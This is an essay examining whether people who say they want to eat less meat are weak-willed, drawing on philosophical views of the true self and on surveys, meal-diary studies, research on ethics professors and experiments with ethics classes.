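Ruth's regret on Saturday looked like evidence that she should trust her wish, and Bratman suggested that she should take such regret into account before choosing. But how people feel about a choice may depend on how long ago they made it. Keinan and Kivetz argue in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people can suffer from too much self-control as well as too little, and that they see this more clearly as time passes.

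In one of their studies, 63 airport travellers and park visitors each recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to recall a choice from either the previous week or at least five years earlier, and one in which they had chosen either work or pleasure. Participants then rated how much they now regretted the choice, from 1 to 7.

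| What they had chosen | Average regret, last week's choice | Average regret, choice at least five years old |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Guilt about choosing pleasure was 3.4 for recent choices and 1.7 for old ones. The feeling of having missed out by choosing work was 2.9 for recent choices and 4.3 for old ones.

In another study, researchers told 124 students about two people, one who had chosen chocolate cake and one who had chosen fruit salad, and asked which now felt more regret. On a scale where 7 meant that the person who ate the fruit salad felt more regret, the average answer was 4.0 if the two had chosen the day before, 4.6 if they had chosen a year before and 5.3 if they had chosen five years before.

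People seem to expect this pattern in themselves, but only when prompted to look far enough ahead. Among train travellers who imagined choosing between the same desserts, 27% thought the fruit salad would be the greater regret a day later, and 78% thought so about five years later. Looking ahead also changed what people chose. In a lottery, 122 students chose either a drug store voucher or a nightlife magazine subscription as their prize. Of those who first considered what they would regret in ten years, 68% picked the magazine, compared with 34% of those who considered the next day and 40% of those who didn't consider regret. Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *Remedying Hyperopia*, found similar effects on real purchases at a shopping mall and over Thanksgiving.

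The groups were small, and each study compared different people instead of following the same people for years. The travellers also picked their own examples, and a sacrifice that someone still remembers after five years was probably a large one.

None of these studies was about meat, and there are reasons to expect a difference. Keinan and Kivetz think that people come to regret restraint because they missed rare pleasures, and one burger is hardly a rare pleasure. In old age, Ruth is unlikely to regret having once ordered chilli, though she might regret it if she had stopped going out on Fridays to avoid temptation. Guilt about eating beef may also last longer than guilt about eating cake, because eating cake harms nobody else. Even if her guilt did fade, that wouldn't show it had been misplaced, since people forget things they were right to feel bad about.

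The results make Saturday's regret weaker evidence than it seemed. Anyone who thinks Ruth should be guided by what she will regret has to say whether they mean tomorrow or in twenty years, because she might regret different things at those times.

### Where observers find the true self

People often describe a conflict like Ruth's by saying that one side is the real her. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied how people decide which side that is. They found that observers, judging by their own moral values, are more likely to see someone's true self in behavior they consider good than in behavior they consider bad. This was true whether the behavior came from a belief or a feeling.

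An observer who approves of eating less meat will therefore tend to find Ruth's wish more authentic than her appetite. A beef farmer who hears the same story may decide that her friends have influenced her and that she is being herself when she eats meat on Fridays. Each will think they have learned something about Ruth, but their judgments may only reflect their own opinions of meat.

Huck's case weakens one source of support for the endorsement view. Readers can easily agree that the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict isn't really his, because nearly all of them approve of the desire he sides with. But few readers conclude that Huck's kindness wasn't his own, even though he sides against it, with a desire they abhor.

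The same finding is awkward for Arpaly's side, because readers may call Huck a good boy at heart just because they approve of what he did. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* discusses theories on which people are responsible for conduct that reveals their true values and cares, whether or not they endorse them. Supporters of these theories often appeal to inverse akrasia, but the paper concludes that they should stop talking about real selves altogether. Arpaly's method can still work without real selves, because an observer can find out whether Ruth notices cattle lorries, and what it takes to make her drop her plan, without deciding which Ruth is the real one. But the observer's own values will still affect which of her reasons they think are good.

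### Idealizing the reflection

Defenders of endorsement can reply that a wish a person sides with counts only if it is stable and would survive the calm, informed deliberation that Arneson described. (Some AI researchers have proposed idealized wishes of this kind as a target for AI systems.) Huck's judgment fails this test because he never examined what he had learned about slavery. Bennett says that Huck can't or won't think in the abstract at all. Leah's wish fails too if she would give it up once she was well.

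But requiring a wish to be stable and informed isn't enough to exclude Leah, who may hold hers for years and know more about nutrition than her doctor does. Defenders have to rule out illness and pressure directly, and then somebody must decide what counts as pressure. Suppose Ruth began to care about cows because a friend showed her a film about farms. People who approve of the result will probably call that education, while the beef farmer will call it manipulation. Endorsement was appealing partly because nobody else had to judge Ruth, and it loses some of that appeal if somebody has to decide whether she was pressured.

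Asking what Ruth would endorse under better conditions also removes the priority given to her actual wish. What she said on Monday is evidence of what she would endorse, but so is her choice to eat the burger, because a calm and informed Ruth might decide that her Friday dinners were worth it. In practice this is close to the view that neither the wish nor the choice has automatic authority.

The two sides still disagree about people like Tom. Suppose that however long and well he reflected, he would still think eating meat harmless and still leave his stew uneaten. A defender of endorsement has to say that Tom doesn't value sparing cows, while Arpaly can say that he cares about cows but has never realized it.

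## How many people want to eat less meat, and what surveys measure

Pollsters have asked many thousands of people about eating less meat. Depending on the question, either two thirds of British adults or about a fifth of British meat eaters want to eat less of it.

### The UK figures

The higher figure, 66%, is the share of people who were open to eating less meat in a 2025 survey by Eating Better and its partner, the Food Foundation. Eating Better is an alliance of 70 organizations that campaigns for "less and better" meat. The 66% combines the 39% who said yes and the 27% who said maybe when the polling firm Savanta asked them in August. In the same survey, 22% said they were eating less meat than a year before, and 10% said more.

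The lower figure comes from *Paths that lead astray* (Laffan, Lades and Delaney, 2023), which surveyed 1,492 UK adults online in October 2021. It asked whether people intended to reduce their meat consumption over the next four weeks, and 279 of 1,296 meat eaters (21.5%) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes". The paper also prints 20.3%, but its table supports 21.5%. Women were more likely than men to intend to eat less meat (25% against 18%), and age made no clear difference.

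The difference in questions is a more likely reason for the gap of more than 40 points than the four years between the surveys. More than half of the gap disappears if we leave out the people who said "maybe". Most of the rest probably comes from the difference between being open to an idea and intending to act on it this month. Dev, who doesn't care about cows and orders the burger because he likes it more, could truthfully say he is open to eating less meat, since he would do it if somebody made a better chilli. Being open to an idea mostly means not having ruled it out. It implies no desire, judgment or intention, so it isn't any of the five states that Ruth's remark on Monday could have expressed.

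It is easy to confuse being open to eating less meat with wanting to eat less. In Eating Better's *Public are willing to reduce meat consumption, but perception gap remains* (2025), the alliance's director says that many people feel alone in their "desire to eat less meat", and cites as evidence that a majority are open to eating less.

The "perception gap" in that title is that most people guess fewer than 40% of the population are open to eating less meat. Eating Better treats this as a misperception, but the guess is close to right if "open" covers only the 39% who said yes outright and not those who said maybe.

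### From openness to intention

Germany makes a better comparison, because several pollsters asked Germans different questions between March 2025 and September 2026. According to the country's environment agency, 54% of people who regularly eat meat can imagine eating less of it (Umweltbundesamt, 2026). *Zielgerichtete Ernährungskommunikation* (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) describes the underlying survey, which covered 2,037 people, 91% of whom ate meat.

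In the newest poll, a September 2026 survey by YouGov and the SINUS-Institut, 43% of German meat eaters agreed that eating less meat, sausage and fish would do them good, but only 27% planned to cut down on meat and sausage "in the near future" (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Weltvegetariertag*). GFI Europe's *HarrisX Umfrage zur Einstellung zu pflanzenbasierten Lebensmitteln in Deutschland* (2025) found that 34% of German adults intended to reduce animal products, with no deadline. When NIM (2025), a market research institute in Nuremberg, asked 2,017 people to pick the label for their current diet, 24% chose "flexitarian", which NIM defines as still eating meat but cutting down as far as possible.

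| What the question gets at | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open to eating less meat, counting "maybe" | 66% of UK adults | Eating Better |
| Openness | Can imagine eating less | 54% of regular meat eaters in Germany | Umweltbundesamt |
| Judgment, about one's own good | Eating less would do me good | 43% of German meat eaters | Ostfriesen-Zeitung |
| Intention, no date | Intend to reduce animal products | 34% of German adults | GFI Europe |
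| Intention, soon | Plan to cut down in the near future | 27% of German meat eaters | Ostfriesen-Zeitung |
| Intention, dated | Intend to cut down within four weeks | 21.5% of UK meat eaters | Laffan and colleagues |
| Reported change | Eating less than a year ago | 22% of UK adults | Eating Better |

The German agency's 54% are people who said they can imagine eating less meat. They didn't say that they want to, or that they think they should. The figure therefore doesn't support the agency's comment that the spirit is willing but settled routines are often stronger, which expresses the weakness-of-will view.

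The 43% did express a judgment, that eating less meat would do them good. Only 27% planned to cut down, so at least 16% of German meat eaters thought this but had no plan to cut down soon. They aren't necessarily akratic, because they may have thought that other considerations mattered more, like Jimmy with his chocolate mousse. The same pattern appears in the US, where YouGov found that 21% of meat eaters agreed that a meatless diet is healthier, and only 31% of those were considering cutting down.

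The table also doesn't follow one group of people from wanting to eat less meat to doing so, and the 22% are not necessarily a subset of the 66%. Different people answered the different questions, and some of those who are eating less may never have wanted to. In the Eating Better survey, 26% of people in households earning under £30,000 were eating less meat than a year before, and 9% were eating more. In households earning over £60,000, 15% were eating less and 15% were eating more. Some of the poorer households had probably cut back only because beef had become too expensive.

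None of these polls included a question about resolutions either. To identify a resolution, a pollster would have to ask whether people expected to be tempted and had decided beforehand what to do about it. Eating Better came closest to asking plainly about first-order desire when it asked people whether they would like to eat more beans and pulses; 44% said yes, although only 24% ate them at least twice a week. This looks like a mild desire that other desires usually outweigh, and people don't usually call that weakness of will. Many people who say they'd like to eat less meat may have the same kind of mild desire.

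### Leading questions and agreeable answers

Surveys often find more people trying to eat less meat than intending to, even though a person can't try to do something without intending to do it. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American research organization that studies attitudes to animal farming, found that 54% of Americans who gave an opinion agreed that they were currently trying to eat fewer animal-based foods.

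The wording explains much of this. Our World in Data's *Dietary choices and meat-eating* (2026) gives the full statement, which the institute used in six surveys between 2017 and 2025, with 7,165 participants in total. The statement covers dairy and eggs as well as meat, and also mentions eating more plant-based foods, such as fruit and grains. Someone who had started eating more fruit but had no plans to eat less meat might easily agree with it.

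People also agreed more readily when the statement was about everybody. In the same 2017 survey, 66.9% said that people should eat fewer animal-based foods and more plant-based ones, 13 points more than said they were trying to. Some of those who agreed but weren't trying may have been like Hare's speaker, who says "ought" and means only that her friends would say so. Others may have sincerely thought that everyone should cut down, themselves included.

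People also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. For example, according to Trade Magazin's *Recent research*, 39% of Hungarians aged 18 to 69 said they would definitely or very likely take part in the 2026 Veganuary challenge, in which people eat vegan food for January. Only 24% had heard of it. So even if everyone who had heard of the challenge planned to join, at least 15% of the age group said they would definitely or very likely join something they had just learned about from the pollster.

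Rethink Priorities, a research organization that often works on animal welfare, raises a similar doubt in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* about the Sentience Institute's surveys. In 2017, 47% of the Americans surveyed supported a ban on slaughterhouses, which Rethink Priorities found extremely surprising because only about 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian.

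It is reasonable to doubt what people say about slaughterhouses, but dismissing it because they eat meat assumes that choices are better evidence of values than words, which is the point in dispute. Somebody with omnivore's akrasia would eat meat and might still welcome a ban, since it would remove the temptation. The Hungarian example is a stronger reason for doubt because it doesn't rely on what anybody eats.

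Inconsistent answers within a single survey are also good evidence. In 2023 two universities and ProVeg, an organization that promotes plant-based food, surveyed 7,500 people in ten European countries. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Most Europeans are reducing their meat consumption, EU-funded survey finds* (2023), 51% of meat eaters claimed to be reducing their meat intake. But only 27% of consumers identified as flexitarians, described in the survey as people who sometimes eat meat but are trying to eat less and often choose plant-based foods instead. Many of the people who said they were cutting down evidently didn't recognize themselves in a description that included often choosing plant-based foods.

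The share of people reported as willing to eat less meat also depends on which answers pollsters count. *Perceptions and willingness to reduce meat consumption among consumers* (Cheikh Ismail, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) found that only 7% of 1,371 adults in the United Arab Emirates were strongly willing. Green Queen's *62% of Americans Willing to Reduce Meat Consumption* reports a Harris poll of over 2,000 people for the charity Humane World for Animals, which found 62% willing, although 55% of Americans ate meat daily or nearly so. Some of the difference may be real, since the Emirati participants came through social media and the researchers' own contacts, and 44% of them cited cultural norms as a barrier. But the 7% includes only people who gave the most emphatic answer, while the 62% includes anyone willing at all.

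A survey question that offers both "more" and "less" as answers is less prone to bias from people who tend to say yes. In the 2026 German poll, 27% of meat eaters said they planned to eat less meat and 2% said they wanted to eat more. A habit of saying yes wouldn't produce such a lopsided result, so the 27% is more believable than most of the larger figures, though a wish to sound responsible might still have inflated it. People also misdescribe the diets they already have. *The Aspirational Plate* (Hankins, 2026) examined in 58 countries the gap between calling oneself vegetarian or vegan and eating accordingly.

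### Why people want to eat less meat

If a fifth of meat eaters really do intend to cut down, what they value depends on their reasons. Surveys differ as much on those reasons as on how many people intend to eat less meat.

| Who answered | Health | Environment | Animals | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK meat eaters who intended to cut down, 2021 (Laffan and colleagues) | 73% | 63% | 52% | 27% |
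| People in ten European countries, 2023 (University of Copenhagen) | 47% | 29% | 26% | – |
| Adults in the United Arab Emirates, 2023 (Cheikh Ismail and colleagues) | 49% | 17% | 11% | – |
| UK adults, 2025 (Eating Better) | 19% | – | 36% | 31% |

Health is the top reason in every row except the last. Trellis' *Animal welfare, environment slip in rankings as reasons to eat less meat* describes a report by the research firm GlobeScan and the nonprofit EAT in which health also ranked first, with 41% giving it as their main reason. In that report, 17% said prices were pushing them towards plant-based food, and fewer cited the treatment of animals.

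British people's views on health probably didn't change as much as the fall from 73% to 19% in four years suggests, because the two surveys asked different questions. Laffan and colleagues asked people who already intended to cut down for their reasons, and let them give several. Eating Better asked about possible motivators. In its survey, 30% of British meat eaters thought eating less meat would harm their health, 26% thought it would help, and the rest expected no difference. People who expect harm are unlikely to be planning to cut down for their health, so most of them would be missing from the 2021 figures.

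Eating Better compared the motives in its 2025 and 2024 surveys and announced that health had fallen sharply. In March 2026 it added a correction, because different groups of people had answered the question each year, but the claim is still among the report's key messages. Health still matters to people when they choose food. In the Food Standards Agency's *FSA survey reveals public’s growing appetite for healthier and more sustainable food* (2026), 75% of people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland said they had changed their eating for health reasons in the past year.

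People can want to eat less meat for their health without valuing animals' welfare. Anna, who is cutting down because of her cholesterol, could get everything she wants by replacing burgers with grilled chicken. More animals would then die for her dinners, because a chicken yields far less meat than a cow.

Many real people seem to want something like Anna's swap. Of the British people who intended to cut down on meat in 2021, 90% meant to eat less red meat and only 41% meant to eat less poultry. In the 2025 survey, 30% of people had cut down on lamb and 26% were eating more fresh chicken. Green Queen's *A Quarter of Americans Are Limiting Meat* says that Americans who limit meat are only cutting back on red meat, and that 86% of them eat poultry at least once a week. Someone who took these people's answers to mean that they wanted to spare animals, and ordered for them on that basis, would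 often order the wrong thing.

Someone who wants to eat less beef because it costs too much may have no objection to beef, and will probably buy more when the price drops or she gets a raise.

Still, people can have more than one reason. Of those in the 2021 survey who intended to cut down, 73% mentioned health and 52% mentioned animals, so at least about a quarter mentioned both. Some of these people later kept meal diaries, in which those who had mentioned animals wanted meat less often and were more likely to regret eating it. Together, the survey's figures imply that about one British meat eater in ten intended to cut down within four weeks and gave animals as a reason. That is a fair estimate of how common people like Ruth are, and it is a lot of people, though far fewer than two thirds of the country.

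### Wanting not to want meat

None of these surveys measured second-order desires. Laffan and colleagues came closest, since they asked people whether they had wanted meat at a particular meal and whether they regretted eating it. But a person can want meat, eat it and regret it without wishing to want it less. In YouGov's American data, 19% of the meat eaters who thought a meatless diet healthier said they felt guilty while eating meat and dairy products. Like regret, this guilt is about eating meat rather than wanting it, and people who feel it may still look forward to eating meat again.

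Pollsters could easily ask a direct question, such as whether people would take a harmless pill that removed their taste for meat. Anna would refuse it and Ruth might accept, although both intend to cut down. To measure second-order volitions, pollsters could ask people who sometimes want meat but also want to eat less of it which desire they would like to act on.

We don't know how many meat reducers endorse their wish in Frankfurt's sense or value it in Lewis's, because no survey has asked them. The German poll comes a little closer to measuring Watson's version, which concerns what people judge best, because it asked for a judgment. But it asked only about what would do people good. Someone who thinks she should eat less meat for the sake of cows, and expects to enjoy her dinners less, might well have disagreed.

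### Whether the wish has weakened since 2024

UK surveys don't show the loss of interest in eating less meat that some recent headlines suggest. Openness to eating less rose from 61% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, while the share of people who said they were cutting down hardly changed. Eating Better's *Public attitudes survey 2024* (2024) found that 24% of people in England said they were eating less meat than a year earlier. The figure for the whole UK in 2025 was 22%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both are somewhat lower than the 29% who said in an earlier British Social Attitudes survey that they had cut down in the past year, according to Sustain's *Three in 10 Britons have reduced meat consumption*, but that was a different survey.

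Comparing different surveys can suggest trends that don't exist. In 2023, 51% of Germans said they made sure to eat little or no meat, according to SINUS-Institut's *Survey*. In 2025, 64% of the Germans in NIM's survey chose "omnivore", which NIM explains as eating meat without restriction. The gap reflects the different questions rather than a large change in eating habits, since people can more easily agree that they eat "little" meat than choose "flexitarian" from a list that also includes "omnivore".

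Even a single survey can show conflicting trends. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of European meat eaters who said they were cutting down rose from 46% to 51%, while the share of consumers who identified as flexitarians fell from 30% to 27%. In the United States, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found no significant trend between 2017 and 2021 in either opposition to animal farming or support for alternatives to animal products.

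The headlines mostly concern shopping. FarmingUK's *Shoppers switch back to meat as plant-based alternatives lose appeal* (2026) reports that British shoppers moved 786 tonnes of purchases from meat substitutes to meat, fish and poultry over the past year. That is roughly 11 grams per person, or about one bite of a burger. People who tire of meat substitutes can still want to eat less meat.

FarmingUK's *Gen Z interest in British meat and dairy gains ground* (2026) gives better reason to suspect a change, reporting that the share of Gen Z intending to buy red meat rose by eight percentage points. This fits with Eating Better's finding that 21% of people aged 18 to 24 were eating more meat than a year before, compared with 9% of those aged 45 to 54. But 24% of the younger group were eating less, slightly more than the 20% of the older group who were. Young people seem to be changing their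 diets more in both directions.

German shopping figures show more clearly how consumption has changed. From January to July 2026, 93% of German households bought meat or poultry, two percentage points fewer than in 2022, but they bought 3% more in total. If the number of households stayed about the same, those that still buy meat are buying about 5% more on average. Sales of sausage and cold cuts fell, so the total including them may have risen by less, and household purchases don't include restaurant meals like Ruth's. Still, the figures don't show the drop we might expect in a country where 27% of meat eaters plan to eat less meat and 2% want to eat more.

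The national total doesn't show whether the 27% are failing to cut down. It could be the same whether they are buying less meat while other people buy more, or buying more themselves.

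## Whether judgments and intentions change what people eat

Meal diaries are better evidence than national sales figures of whether people who plan to eat less meat fail to do so. If Ruth plans to cut down but eats a burger and regrets it the next day, she seems to have failed by her own standards. If she doesn't regret it, her wish to eat less meat may never have mattered much to her, or her plan may never have covered that meal.

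### What meat reducers ate

Laffan and colleagues followed 633 UK adults who had said in autumn 2021 that they intended to eat less meat over the next four weeks. On up to two days in the following weeks, they wrote short notes about the previous day's breakfast, lunch and dinner. The participants then answered questions about each meal, including whether they had wanted meat, what they had eaten and, if they had eaten meat, whether they regretted it. Writing the notes first was meant to help them remember each meal instead of guessing from their habits.

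The diaries covered 2,777 meals. People wanted meat at 33.1% of them (35.3% according to a table in the same paper), ate it at 26.9%, and ate it and regretted it at 12.5%. For someone who eats three meals a day, that is five or six meat meals a week, of which she regrets two or three. People ate meat at about 750 meals and regretted it at about 350 of those, or 46%.

They also wanted meat more often than they ate it, so they wanted it and went without at no fewer than 6% of meals. Some of this was probably restraint, but some people may have had no meat in the house. "Wanting" covered everything from a strong craving to thinking some meat would be nice.

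The odds of eating meat were about 14 times as high when a reducer's companions were eating it, and about 13 times as high at dinner as at breakfast. People were also more likely to want, eat and regret meat in restaurants and cafés than at home.

### Why a meat meal isn't always a lapse

Someone can eat meat and still keep to a plan to eat less of it. If Ruth cuts down from ten meat meals a week to seven, as she planned, her food diary will still include seven meat meals. To know whether Friday's burger was a lapse, we would have to know which meals she had meant to change, or that the burger was her eighth meat meal that week.

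Laffan and colleagues make the same point with the example of someone who intends to eat less meat in the coming weeks, but not to give it up at Sunday dinner with the family. They asked people whether they intended to cut down, but not by how much. They also counted chicken as meat in the diaries, although in their national survey most people who intended to cut down didn't plan to eat less poultry. So when Anna swaps a burger for grilled chicken, as she intended, it still counts as a meat meal.

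The 26.9% could even be a success, since people who had no plan to cut down may have eaten meat much more often. The paper doesn't make that comparison.

Laffan and colleagues asked people about regret, and treat the regretted meat meals as the closest thing they have to a measure of failure. They could have asked people beforehand what they intended to eat at each meal, but making such specific plans may help people keep to them, so the question could have changed what they ate.

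### What the regretted meals show

The four views read these meals differently.

| View | The 46% of meat meals that people regretted | The 54% that they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Meat eating is weakness of will | Probable failures, if the person still judged meat worse or had resolved to avoid it | Meals the plan allowed, or meals the person has explained away |
| People value what they endorse | The person acted on a desire she sides against | She sides with eating meat at this meal, or has given up minding |
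| People value what they choose | She cares about the cow, but less than about the meat | She preferred the meat |
| Neither has automatic authority | It depends on whether the regret responds to a good reason | It depends on whether her contentment does |

If most reducers were indifferent, we would expect much less regret than this. But the 46% is a generous count, because it includes everyone who gave any answer except "not at all" on a 5-point scale, so slight regret counts as much as strong regret. Asking people about regret may also have produced some of it, and people who had just said they intended to cut down had a reason to say they felt regret.

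People also had little choice about some of the meals they regretted. The odds of eating meat and regretting it were about three times as high when somebody else had chosen the food. If Ruth's aunt serves lamb, Ruth may eat it out of politeness and regret it without ever having thought that eating it was the worse option.

The 54% could be too generous in the other direction, since people who have explained away their conflict about meat won't report regret.

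People who gave animal welfare as a reason for cutting down wanted meat less often than the other reducers and regretted eating it more, but they didn't clearly eat less of it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply weigh their concern for animals against their enjoyment of meat, because then someone who cares more about animals and wants meat less should eat less of it.

The estimate is imprecise, though. The odds of eating meat at a given meal were 9% lower for people with this motive, but the data are compatible with anything from about 27% lower to 13% higher. The other reducers also had reasons to eat less meat, and some of these, such as concern about cholesterol, may restrain people as much as concern for animals does. So the diaries suggest that people who care about animals fail more often by their own standards, but they don't rule out that this concern modestly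 affects what people eat.

### Trying to resist and giving in

Another way to look for failure is to ask what people were doing when they gave in, rather than how they felt afterwards. Lades and Delaney (2024), in *Self-control failures, as judged by themselves*, criticize the usual definition, in which a person makes a plan (Ruth's Monday), acts against it (Friday) and later regrets it (Saturday). They point out that she could have learned something new by Friday, and that nobody has shown why her preferences on Monday and Saturday should count for more than her preference on Friday.

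They count an action as a self-control failure if a person tried to resist a desire and acted on it anyway. Trying to resist is evidence that the person would have preferred to do something else at the time, not just on reflection, so an observer doesn't have to choose between Ruth's views on different days.

Lades and Delaney asked 248 students to divide the previous day into episodes and to report the desires they had felt in each. The students reported 3,676 desires and tried to resist 1,633 of them. They acted on 531 of those anyway, or 14% of all the desires. (More than half of the students had also supplied the data for the earlier study by Delaney and Lades, so this isn't independent confirmation of it.)

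| Desires to eat | Tried to resist | Didn't try to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Ate | 57 | 412 |
| Didn't eat | 170 | 119 |

By this measure, only 12% of the occasions when students satisfied a desire to eat were failures. This is compatible with the 46% from the meal diaries, because the students were not meat reducers and most of their desires to eat presumably had nothing to do with meat. But it shows how much the failure rate could depend on how failure is defined. When students tried to resist eating, they succeeded three times out of four.

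The definition is both too narrow and too broad. As Lades and Delaney acknowledge, it leaves out Ruth if she says "Same for me, please" before she has thought about it. It also includes her if she tells herself no, talks to a colleague for ten minutes and then orders the burger because she has changed her mind, though changing her mind isn't akrasia.

The study also measured positive feelings on a scale from 0 to 6. They averaged 4.35 in episodes without a self-control failure, 3.90 in episodes with one and 3.54 in episodes with two or more, after adjusting for how many desires people had and acted on. When students ate something they had wanted, their positive feelings were 0.45 points lower if they had first tried to resist.

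This matters for the view that people value what they choose. If Ruth weighs her concern for the cow against the pleasure of the burger and chooses the burger, the trade is worthwhile only if she gets that pleasure. A burger that she orders after arguing with herself may be worth less to her than the £5 she expected. But a bad mood may instead be what makes temptation harder to resist. Lades and Delaney also tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions about welfare from this sample.

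Nobody has yet published the equivalent figures for meat reducers from the British diary study. Laffan and colleagues planned to analyze attempts to resist, but they analyzed the desire for meat instead and left those attempts for later work.

### Ethics professors who think eating meat is bad

The people who kept the diaries already intended to eat less meat. But someone can think eating meat is wrong without intending to eat less of it, so several researchers have studied whether moral judgment alone is associated with a different diet. If such an association exists, it should appear among professional ethicists.

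In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed professors at universities in five US states. They heard back from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The professors rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a scale from very morally bad to very morally good, and then said whether they had eaten any at their last evening meal.

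| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated it morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Meals a week that included it | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as the professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but the difference in what the two groups had eaten at their last evening meal was small enough to be due to chance. The ethicists reported eating less mammal meat in a typical week, but those figures are less reliable. Of the professors who said they ate it at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal. Even if they ate it only in the evening, the figure should have been about 14%.

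In the published version of *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) concluded that ethicists did not behave significantly better than the other groups on any of the issues they studied, which also included voting and giving to charity.

For meat, moral judgment was more closely tied to behavior than this suggests. Among professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who thought eating mammals was bad had eaten one at their last evening meal, compared with 51% of those who didn't think so. If 60% of these professors had condemned it, as 60% of the ethicists did, and each opinion had gone with the same diet as before, about 34% would have eaten mammal meat that evening, 11 points fewer than actually did. The ethicists' actual figure was 8 points lower than that of these professors. So the ethicists ate roughly as we would expect from their opinions, though the survey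 was too small to distinguish that 8-point difference from chance.

Across all three groups, 27% of the professors who rated regularly eating mammals as bad had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. These people are the best candidates for omnivore's akrasia so far, since they were used to thinking about ethics and had just stated their judgment. But the judgment was about *regularly* eating mammals, so someone who eats steak once a month could make it without disapproving of her own diet. The professors could also have thought that eating meat was bad but still the better choice that evening, all things considered.

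None of the twelve professors who gave eating meat the harshest possible rating had eaten mammal meat at that meal. Hare would have expected this of people who sincerely condemned it. On his view, the milder ratings could come from people whose concern was real but often outweighed. But twelve is a small number, and some of these professors may have come to condemn eating meat after they had stopped doing it.

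A similar survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries, by other researchers, again found that ethicists behaved much like other professors on most issues, but they were more likely to be vegetarian. This doesn't show that doing ethics changed their diet, since people who already care about animals may be more likely to become ethicists. To find out, researchers would have to teach the ethics of meat to one group of people but not to another.

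### What students bought after a class on meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports this experiment, conducted at the University of California, Riverside. Peter Singer, who is well known for arguing against eating animals, and Bradford Cokelet expected the students to buy less meat. Eric Schwitzgebel, who had studied the ethics professors, expected no detectable change.

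Researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute video at home. The other group did the same with material on giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the first group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

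The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made with their campus cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, because cheaper ones were mostly snacks and drinks. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in each group. Afterwards, the share was 45% among the students who had studied meat and still 52% among the others.

Two other experiments found something similar. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, taught 730 more students and compared the 113 whose receipts they had with 226 students who weren't taking the courses. They also summarize an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in economics classes at Occidental College, where students learned about meat's effects on the climate and health.

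| Experiment | Students with purchase records | Purchases with meat, taught group | Purchases with meat, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, 2017 | 495 | 52% before, 45% after | 52% before, 52% after |
| Riverside, 2019 | 339 | 51% before, 42% after | 52% before, 53% after |
| Occidental College | 215 | 58% before, 54% after | 65–67% throughout |

All of these studies have weaknesses. At Riverside the researchers couldn't assign every student to a group at random, and in 2019 the comparison group was students with neighboring ID numbers. At Occidental the two groups differed before the class. Purchases without meat also included bottled water, chocolate and large frappuccinos, so some of the fall in the share of purchases with meat could reflect more snacking rather than more meatless meals.

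In 2017 the researchers also sent the students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes. Only 10% of the vouchers were spent on a vegetarian or vegan purchase, and the researchers found no clear difference between students who had studied different topics. But students used only 373 vouchers, so chance could have hidden an effect nearly as large as the one in the receipts.

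The researchers searched the 2017 receipts for students who had become vegetarian and found only one who had bought meat before the class and clearly ate vegetarian meals after it. Most of the change came from many students buying meat slightly less often, which is what meat reducers say they want to do.

### Changing what people buy without changing their minds

Students' opinions about factory-farmed meat were only weakly connected to their purchases. In 2017, these opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much meat students bought, and their stated plans accounted for about 5%. These figures cast doubt on the obvious explanation for the class's effect, which is that it persuaded students that eating meat was wrong and they acted accordingly.

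The second Riverside experiment allows an estimate of how much of the fall in meat purchases persuasion could explain. The share of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%. After the class, 35% of the larger purchases by students who held this opinion contained meat, compared with 50% for those who didn't. If adopting the opinion lowers the share of a student's larger purchases that contain meat by the full 15 points, the 17-point rise in students holding it would lower the average by less than 3 points, whereas the average actually fell by 9.

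These numbers are rough, and the true fall could have been as small as 3.5 points. Still, much of the change probably came from students whose answer to the question stayed the same. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some of them already believed eating meat was unethical and, after the class, made a definite plan to act on that belief. If that is right, those students had been falling short of their own standards, and a reminder was enough to help. Other students may have found ham less appetizing without forming a new opinion or plan.

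Someone who thinks people value what they choose can answer that the class made students care more about animals, so they ordered meat less often. A student could care more and still give the same answer about whether eating meat is unethical. The receipts can't show whether students came to care more or overcame weakness of will. But they are evidence against the idea that students' concern was too slight to matter, because an hour of reading and discussion was enough to change some of their orders.

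In 2019, half of the discussion groups began by watching the film, including its footage of factory farms. Meat fell from 51% to 37% of the larger purchases for students in these groups, and from 50% to 47% for the others. But the students who saw the film were no more likely to call factory-farmed meat unethical or to say they would avoid it. The film may have changed what students bought without changing what they said, which is the reverse of what people usually worry such films do. Fewer than 60 students in each of the two conditions had receipts, so the difference in purchases could easily be chance.

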